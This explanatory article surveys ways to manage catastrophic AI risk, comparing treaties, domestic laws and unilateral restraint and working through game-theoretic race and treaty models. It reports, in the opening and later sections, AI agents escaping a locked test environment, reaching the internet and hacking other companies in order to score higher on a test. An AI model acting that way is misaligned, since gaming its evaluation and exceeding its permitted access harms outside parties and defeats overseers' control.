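# Managing catastrophic AI risk by treaty and legislation or by unilateral action

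## The options: agreement between states, legislation and acting alone

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse, war or the AI's own actions. Governments that want to reduce this risk can make agreements with other governments, pass laws at home, or act alone using their existing powers. The choice between these options became an actively debated political question in the summer and autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents at leading AI companies and public warnings from their researchers.

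Misuse is probably the easiest form of the risk to picture. A capable model could help a small group design a new pathogen or attack a power grid. The second form is war, where states build AI into weapons or someone uses it to probe another country's nuclear command systems. The third is loss of control. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". In February they judged that the systems of the day lacked the abilities for this. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models equipped to carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's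 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The episode ended, so it does not meet the definition, but it makes the February judgement look less reliable.

All of these dangers can cross borders. A pathogen travels with its hosts, and a model is a file that nobody can recall once its developer publishes it for download. The agents in the July break-in reached companies that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and they could have reached companies abroad just as easily over the internet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research nonprofit, published a draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty makes the broadest version of the argument, that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, would threaten every state wherever it was built. That forecast is disputed, but even without it, a government that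 supervises its own companies perfectly is still exposed to the dangers created by companies elsewhere.

### How companies make a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Nearly all these models use deep learning. A developer feeds examples to a very large network of simple processing units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths, called the model's "weights", hold everything it has learned. Engineers do not write the model's abilities by hand, and it sometimes gains abilities they did not predict.

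A company's staff first collect and clean examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the company trains a neural network on billions or trillions of these examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Finally, the company adds software around the model, such as a chat window or tools for operating a computer. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

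Most proposed limits on AI refer to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, the first of which was OpenAI's GPT-4. South Korean rules use roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point, and a Chinese standards framework has a special tier near the same level, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website.

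Hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100 chip from the US company Nvidia. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision common in training, and a large cluster might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a hundred thousand H100s would finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in roughly a month. Sixteen H100s, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, would need about 500 years. A regulator might therefore be able to set a threshold that covers the largest developers but not universities.

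The supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Few organisations can pay for all this. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the top American companies. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, cites private AI investment of $110 billion in the United States and expected Chinese AI investment of $98 billion for 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the first covers only private money. It is clearer that the two countries together outspend the rest of the world. The United States also hosts most of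 the world's AI supercomputers, with China second.

This concentration may not last. Distillation, which trains a cheap model on the outputs of a stronger one, cannot advance the frontier, but it spreads the stronger model's abilities to people with far less hardware. More of the recent progress has also come from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer while it answers, and a limit on training compute does not restrict the latter.

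### The routes and an example of each

A treaty binds states under international law, while looser agreements commit governments only politically. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary announced a protocol, to be set up with China, for keeping advanced models from terrorists, and it may turn out to be only a political commitment. Under MIRI's strict draft treaty, the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. The parties would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4, and would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices) into monitored facilities. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports milder proposals from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons,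 is the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that builds improved versions of itself would be harder still.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes to bind the people and companies in its jurisdiction. California's SB 53, for example, requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents, including the theft of a model's weights.

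Incentives such as subsidies, tax breaks or offers of other work leave the decision with the developer or researcher but change how attractive each choice is. The International Science and Technology Center, for example, offered Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work as an alternative to weapons development. MIRI cites it as a precedent for its own proposed restrictions on AI research.

The other options need no foreign government's consent and no new law. In unilateral restraint, one country or company limits its own AI development without waiting for others, as OpenAI did when it paused its model training after the July break-in. In executive action, a government acts under powers it already has. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release.

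Unilateral coercion means that one state uses export controls, sabotage or force to hinder another's AI development without an agreement that authorises it. The United States did this in October 2022, when it began to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. Unilateral coercion can also be executive action, which is defined by where a government gets its authority rather than by whom the measure affects. The chip controls were both, because the Commerce Department issued them under existing law.

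Several of the routes can be used either to stop frontier development or to pace it, which means deliberately controlling its speed without stopping it. Martin traces the preference for pacing to a kind of fatalism in the industry. On this view, someone will eventually build whatever can be built, so an indefinite pause looks impractical, but slowing development somewhat might give safeguards time to catch up.

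### How the routes mix

A treaty binds governments, but companies train most AI models, so each government has to implement its commitments through domestic rules. MIRI's draft treaty would require every signatory to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research restrictions and document compliance.

A country can also pass a law that takes effect only when other countries act. Congress could, for instance, cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP from the day China enforces the same cap. This is a conditional commitment, a promise or law that binds one party only once named others accept the same limit. It removes the risk of stopping alone, but it achieves nothing until the others act.

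A treaty may authorise force. Under MIRI's draft, signatories with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could restrict trade and freeze assets. If other methods failed, they could launch narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks, which the treaty's governing council would review. An attack by one signatory on another would enforce rules that both had accepted, but a state that never signed would see little difference between such an attack and unilateral coercion. If a treaty begins with two parties, almost every state is outside it.

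Amodei's plan uses several approaches in sequence. Anthropic has committed, without waiting for its rivals, to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. He then wants the leading companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the US and other democratic governments. He also wants those governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

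### Five tests for comparing the routes

The tests are speed, coverage, durability, legitimacy and the cost of acting on a mistaken judgement.

- Speed is the time between a decision and a real change in what developers do. Bengio and colleagues report an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a measure that takes two years to arrive meets agents able to handle tasks roughly ten times as complex. A company can halt its own training run the same day.

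- Coverage is the share of the danger that a measure reaches: which countries and companies, which chips, and which ways of improving a model. OpenAI's pause covered one company. MIRI's draft would cover two countries at first, but would restrict research as well as training, because better algorithms lower the amount of compute that a dangerous model needs.

- Durability is whether a measure survives a change of government or a loss of public interest. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order at a stroke, while a state leaving MIRI's treaty would have to give 12 months' notice. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that lasting international rules mostly follow disasters, as nuclear safety norms followed Chernobyl, and that their quality depends on work done beforehand. They draw the lessons from three case studies, one of which, the response to COVID-19, is a cautionary tale. The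 pattern is plausible but thinly supported.

- Legitimacy is whether the people and states that live under a measure accept the authority behind it. A law that an elected legislature has debated starts with an advantage here over an emergency decree. A council of two great powers that sets limits for everyone else starts with a handicap, and governments or companies that dispute a rule's authority have more reason to look for ways around it.

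- The cost of acting on a mistaken judgement counts errors in both directions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A needless slowdown would delay useful science and medicine and hurt investors, at a time when, by Axios' figures, roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A needless delay could end in a catastrophe that nobody can reverse. The routes also differ in how easily a government can undo them. A company can restart a training run that it stopped for no good reason, but no one can take back an air strike on a harmless data centre.

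### Who wants what in late 2026

Both campaigners and AI companies support an international agreement, though they want different things from it. MIRI wants a treaty that stops work on superintelligence, which goes a good deal further than slowing down together. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme technological risks, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination that world leaders made at the United Nations in September, and asked for practical solutions to match the urgency (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a letter urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. On September 12, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

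Others want a halt or a ban without waiting for a treaty. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to prohibit superintelligence now rather than wait for another warning shot. In the US Senate, Bernie Sanders called in early December for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. He allowed that the experts' fears might prove misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. His ban bill has not moved since it went to committee in September, but his side will control both chambers of Congress from January, as Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Sanders does not want to ban AI in general, which the US administration has also called "super intelligence" since September.

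Trump rejects any slowdown. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he accepts the need for some regulation without giving specifics, and argues that winning the competition with China would itself help address the risks. Later in September, he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared the warnings to "hoaxes" such as global warming (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that his allies call the fears overblown or self-serving, and that Congress was divided and inactive at the time. Trump has not refused every safety measure, however, since he issued the June order on testing models before release.

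In July 2025, China became the first major power to propose a dedicated international institution for AI, according to a post on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog. But Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' confidential model weights and training processes.

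## Why states race, and how one actor's mistake can harm everyone

Many opponents of an AI slowdown accept that the technology could be dangerous, but object that a country which holds back will lose to one that does not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in 2024, writing that being months behind could mean being left behind for good, and that any arms control arrangement around superintelligence looked "extremely unstable" if the race was close. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him at length and argues that he has the incentives wrong. Both positions can be modeled with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The models leave out most of politics, but they make it easier to see which assumption a conclusion depends on.

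### A game between two countries

Suppose two equally matched countries each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. A safe sole lead is worth 10, and being left behind is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 6. A catastrophe is worth −50 to each. Racing by either country causes a catastrophe with probability p, and if both race, each has an even chance of taking the lead.

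A country that races alone then expects 10 × (1 − p) − 50 × p. The table gives the expected results for two values of p.

| | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races alone: the racer | 7 | 4 |
| One races alone: the other country | −2.5 | −5 |
| Both race | 2.25 each | −0.5 each |

At 5%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 2.25 instead of −2.5 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2.25, although each would get 6 if both held back. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

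At 10%, racing against a restrained rival yields only 4, so a country that trusts the other to hold back prefers to hold back too. Mutual restraint is now a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a country whose rival races gets −0.5 by racing and −5 by holding back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

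The switch happens at p = 1/15, or about 6.7%. In general, the threshold is the gain from a sole lead divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a catastrophe, both measured relative to mutual restraint. Here that is 4 / (4 + 56).

Passing the threshold does not by itself produce cooperation, because a country still does better by holding back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. It needs to be at least 69% confident at p = 10%, but only 33% at p = 20%. A greater danger therefore makes restraint easier to sustain between suspicious governments, as long as both believe in the danger.

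If two governments disagree about the risk, the more sceptical one decides the outcome. Suppose one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 10%. The first will race whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, will race too. Persuading one great power that the risk is serious therefore achieves little until the other also believes it. This is a practical concern, because Trump has compared the warnings to hoaxes.

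The game also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If each racing country carried an independent 10% risk, the chance of catastrophe when both raced would be 19%, and mutual racing would yield a payoff of −5.45. A country would then do slightly better by holding back, even if its rival raced. With independent risks, this is true whenever each racer's risk exceeds about 9%. The usual claim that nobody can leave the race therefore depends on an assumption about how risks combine, which people on both sides often leave unstated.

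### How much risk is enough

The LessWrong post uses a slightly different game, in which losing is as bad as winning is good and nothing happens if neither side builds. If catastrophe is also as bad as winning is good, its probability must exceed 50% for mutual restraint to be stable. That threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10%.

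*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* responds in part to Hunter Ash, a commentator who argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for AI. A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but on the pessimists' own view, building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that has held back cannot retaliate once its rival succeeds. The post replies that the cost of losing doesn't affect the threshold. That is correct, because the threshold compares racing with restraint when the rival is already holding back. But the cost of losing affects how much trust a country needs. If being left behind is worth −10 instead of 0 in the game above, the threshold stays at 6.7%, while the confidence needed at p = 10% rises from 69% to 82%. The problem Ash raises makes an agreement considerably harder to start, but doesn't rule one out.

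*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, presents a more detailed version in which two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The first country to build AGI gets A and the other gets B, but both lose c if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller. For example, if the cautious country would still win 30% of the time, the game is a coordination game only if c is more than a fifth of the difference between A and B.

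Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. A country can then punish a rival that accelerates by accelerating for the rest of the game. This threat deters best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because both sides then expect many more rounds of ordinary returns from cooperation, which they would lose by accelerating. The threat weakens as AGI comes to look imminent. This favours an early agreement, although governments may not take the danger seriously until late.

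Katzke and Futerman (2025) are more optimistic in *The Manhattan Trap*. They call the race a trust dilemma and think a treaty would probably need little enforcement. They argue that no state would want to build superintelligence if it had even limited trust that others were not building it. This holds if governments are rational and already put the risk above the threshold, which is a lot to assume. Root (2026) is more guarded in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finding that cumulative risks, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

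Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a gap in ability between a front-runner and a laggard. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Their main variable is C, the cost of losing control, measured in units where a safe win is worth 1. If the rivals are equal, the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable, their formulas give these results:

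- Below a C of about 1.6, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, both would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Doubling the measure of technological uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be confident that it would win by cutting corners.

A less familiar problem arises when the rivals are unequal. Suppose the front-runner would win 88% of the time if both were careful. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. The laggard is harder to persuade, because caution would mean giving up its best chance of winning.

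In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, and safely, so pausing is closer to proceeding with maximum care than to giving up superintelligence. It would be harder to persuade governments to accept a long prohibition. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly perceive the risk, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a prohibition. Public concern does seem to be rising, but polls are weak evidence of what a president or a politburo would risk.

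### Whether there is a single prize

Another objection is that all these models assume a race with one finish line, while the United States and China compete over chips, military uses, robots, commercial adoption and technical standards. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares the competition to a pentathlon and wants resilience and risk management to be central to national AI strategy. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge several overlapping races and mention evidence that the United States may focus more on building frontier models and China more on spreading their use. They also allow for a second-mover advantage, where the follower profits from the leader's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, challenge the idea that winning would bring a decisive advantage.

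But superintelligence could be different from every earlier stage of the contest. If AI can rapidly improve itself, a lead of months could become permanent, as Aschenbrenner fears, and the other events of the pentathlon would stop mattering. The division of interests is also not clear-cut. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. And even if there is no single prize, two governments that believe there is one will race just as hard.

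Nobody can settle this by observation until someone builds such a system. But if the objection is right, an agreement becomes easier to reach. In the two-country game, cutting the value of a sole lead from 10 to 7 lowers the threshold for stable restraint from 6.7% to under 2%. A limit on frontier training would also leave both countries free to compete in everything else.

### Racing to the precipice

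In the discussion so far, each country has chosen only whether to race. In practice, a developer can also decide how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the standard model of that decision.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

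When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the solution is short. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, the probability that a rival's AI would have worked times the enmity towards that rival. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is

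1 − μ/(en)

whenever μ is smaller than en, and zero otherwise.

When μ = 2, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as half the whole range of capability. At maximum enmity, the formula then gives no risk of disaster with two teams and a 60% risk with five. Halving the enmity among the five teams lowers the risk to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between rivals and encouraging teams to merge.

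Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 2 and maximum enmity, the risk rises from zero to 33% if each team learns its own capability, and to about 42% if everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is just behind. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for everyone to know every team's capability than for each team to know only its own. When each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams reduce the danger, since the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

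This complicates the case for openness between rivals, because inspectors who check whether a country is keeping to a limit may also reveal how close it is to leading the race. But the model does not include a treaty. Its teams use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, while parties to a treaty could also use it to confirm that nobody is cheating.

Every team in this model must build, although all of them may choose total safety, as in the two-team example without information. Roussel and colleagues adapted the framework by replacing the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing, and by allowing the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of a safe win. They then identified when two countries would pause if they trusted each other, and when only the front-runner would pause.

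### Agreements without an enforcer

No world government can compel the United States or China to keep a promise, so a treaty between them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it. The economist Scott Barrett developed the theory of such agreements for environmental treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he used two models, one in which countries decide whether to join and one in which they interact indefinitely. In both, self-enforcing agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

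For example, suppose 200 countries share a polluted sea. Cleaning up costs a country 5 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 2, so no country cleans up alone. If three countries clean up together, each pays 5 and receives 6. If one of them left, the other two would stop as well, because each would be paying 5 to receive 4. The leaver would then lose its gain of 1, so it has a reason to stay. But a fourth country would pay 5 to receive an extra 2, so it stays out and benefits for free. The treaty stops at three members, who gain 1 each, although full cooperation would give every country a net gain of 395. If the benefit were 0.03 instead of 2, the stable treaty would have 167 members, but each would gain only 0.01.

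*International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, concludes that a few countries can gain a lot from cooperating, but many countries can sustain cooperation only when there is little to gain. Its example of success is the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had four parties. Karp and Simon (2012) object that pessimism about large coalitions came from particular formulas, and they identify conditions under which a large coalition is stable even when the gains are large.

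On this theory, the prospects for an agreement on frontier AI look good for now, because two countries account for most of the spending. They will look worse if cheaper training brings in more countries. A country outside the agreement could not only enjoy its benefits for free but also cause the catastrophe by itself, whereas a single polluter only makes the sea somewhat dirtier.

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett later found an exception to his pessimism for damage that arrives suddenly at a threshold. If staying below the threshold is valuable enough, he writes, "nature herself enforces" the agreement. Here too, a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which every country wants to do its share once the others do theirs.

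### Experiments with a known and an unknown threshold

That argument assumes everyone knows where the threshold is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this assumption in a laboratory. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be had no effect on cooperation, but uncertainty about where the threshold was made cooperation collapse.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a second experiment, which tested how uncertain a threshold must be before cooperation collapses. The experiment put 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every member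 lost €15. The players first announced proposals and non-binding pledges, then made their real contributions. In one version the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In the others, a computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150 after the players had contributed. An equal share of 150 chips cost each player €6, well below the €15 they would lose if the group fell short.

In theory, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the threshold could lie anywhere in a range no wider than 15.8 chips. The chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return, and it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one divided by the width of the range. Buying it is therefore worthwhile only if €15 divided by the width is at least €0.95.

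| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | What the ten groups achieved | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | Four were certain to avoid it, six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | One reduced the probability of catastrophe by 7% | 18% |

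Cooperation broke down at a range width between 10 and 20, as the theory predicted, and honesty declined with it. Players mostly used pledges to signal what they would do when the range was narrow, and to coax contributions out of others when it was wide. They still gave more than the zero expected under pure self-interest, partly because ten of the chips were so cheap. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews later experiments and reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing no threshold.

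Nobody knows at what level of training compute, if any, an AI model becomes uncontrollable, and this uncertainty may make cooperation harder. Existing limits and reference points run from 10²⁴ to about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundredfold range. A treaty can set an exact limit, but that would not reduce the uncertainty about where danger begins. Research that narrowed the range might do more for cooperation than further arguments about how bad a catastrophe would be.

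The experiment's numbers don't carry over to governments. The dividing line moves with the stakes, so a loss ten times as large would allow a range ten times as wide. Governments that expected extinction might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty. The students also had no inspectors and no way to punish a defector, and they played for real only once. The experiment is informative about goodwill and non-binding pledges, which would be most of what an informal understanding between Washington and Beijing could rely on.

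### A model with monitoring

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreement in which both countries pay for monitoring. In the main example, each country receives a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while its rival keeps waiting, it receives 3.2 and the rival receives 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring resolves it because a country that detects a secret advance in time restarts its own programme, which reduces the cheat's payoff to 1.0.

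A detection probability of about 32% is enough to remove the initial temptation to cheat, because a country that cheats then expects a payoff no higher than the 2.5 it gets from complying. This deters cheating but doesn't prevent it, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time.

The agreement then weakens over time. Both countries stop improving their models, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a secret programme launched later catches up faster. If the follower starts one when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it starts two years later, it needs under six. Monitoring has to become more intensive to detect a secret programme in time, and after month 18.9 it costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it means the agreement never starts.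 If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, the agreement lasts to month 25.5.

When rivals are nearly equal, the follower catches up sooner. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. In the main example, no agreement between two such rivals can start unless monitoring is cheaper. The time available and the prospects for an agreement therefore depend heavily on the size of the American lead.

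Extreme danger gives countries a reason to agree, but in Gan's model it can also take away their means of punishing cheats. This differs from the simple games above, where more danger always helped cooperation. When Gan assumes an 80% chance of catastrophe in a full race, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching its rival cheating. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The agreement becomes workable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and it lasts until month 10.4.

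Gan chose the national payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the figures in months are not forecasts, though the direction of the effects is more credible. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, so even a well-designed agreement may never begin.

### The unilateralist's curse

One actor can harm everyone by mistake, even without rivalry. Suppose five actors all want what is best for the world, and each can take some step alone, such as publishing the weights of a powerful model. If the step is harmful, and each actor independently has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

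*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. The most optimistic member of the group makes the decision for everyone, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be. One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Many others could have introduced wild rabbits but had not.

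Their general advice is that an actor in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They describe several ways to do so:

- The actors can share their evidence and reasoning first. This may fail if they still disagree afterwards, or if the information is itself what they should not spread.
- Each can ask what it would believe if everyone else had judged the step a mistake, since only then does its own decision matter. In one of their worked cases, two actors should each require an estimated benefit of 0.54 before acting, and four actors a benefit of 1, where a lone actor would require only more than zero.
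- They can defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote, while keeping their own opinions. In the five-actor example, a majority would wrongly approve the step less than 1% of the time.

Scientists have shown this kind of deference before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. National laws are less effective against a problem that crosses borders. If each country decides for itself, the most permissive one exposes all the others to the risk, and the unilateralist's curse applies to states as it did to companies.

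The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block a decision. If a good treaty needs five ratifications and each government has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the UN Security Council as an example. Requiring unanimity before anyone may act therefore replaces the risk that one actor wrongly goes ahead with the risk that one actor wrongly blocks the others.

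The argument fails when inaction is the larger danger. Suppose an emergency calls for someone to act, and each of five governments independently has a 30% chance of recognising it. If any of them may act alone, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. A majority vote would approve action only 16% of the time. An actor rarely knows in advance whether acting or waiting is more dangerous, so the case for deferring is strongest when a step is irreversible and waiting would do little harm. An attack on a foreign data centre is irreversible, but its supporters would deny that waiting would do little harm.

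The model also assumes that actors have good intentions and make independent errors. Better judgement about the common good won't stop a company that is willing to release a dangerous product for profit. And if five governments all rely on the same mistaken intelligence, a vote among them offers little protection.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, defends people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar objection, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They answer that history may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures, and that a fair vote might include everyone affected instead of only those able to act. They also concede that where strong pressure to conform already holds people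 back, the curse may have done some good by offsetting it.

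## One country or company slowing down alone

In unilateral restraint, one actor holds back while the others go ahead, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. It can begin at once. In July 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked outside websites, both companies paused training on their new models. They largely resumed once they had strengthened their internal safeguards, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, by the US think tank Center for American Progress (2026). A developer can clearly stop if it wants to, but it is much less clear how much this reduces risk if nobody else joins in.

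### How much time a solo slowdown buys

Suppose the best US models are 12 months of normal progress away from dangerous AI, and Chinese companies are six months behind and moving at the same speed. If the US companies carry on, they will reach the dangerous level in 12 months. If they stop for good, the Chinese companies will reach it in 18 months, so the halt will delay dangerous AI by six months, the length of the US lead.

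Slowing down gains as much time as stopping. At half speed, the US companies stay ahead for 12 months and make six months' worth of progress in that time, so they again gain six months.

The gain is larger only if the followers slow down too. Suppose the Chinese companies can catch up to the best public US model at the usual speed by copying, but move at half speed once they have nothing left to copy. They would then need six months to catch up and another 24 to reach the dangerous level, so the US halt would gain 18 months instead of six.

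Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models reliably do what people intend. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

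A six-month lead is shorter than both figures. A solo slowdown could therefore be long enough only if Chinese companies also slowed down, or if the United States first extended its lead. IFP, a Washington policy institute, recommends extending the lead through tighter chip controls, measures against distillation and better protection of model weights. Tokenfeed reports that Anthropic has sketched a scenario for 2028 in which such policies produce a lead of 12 to 24 months.

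### The size of the American lead

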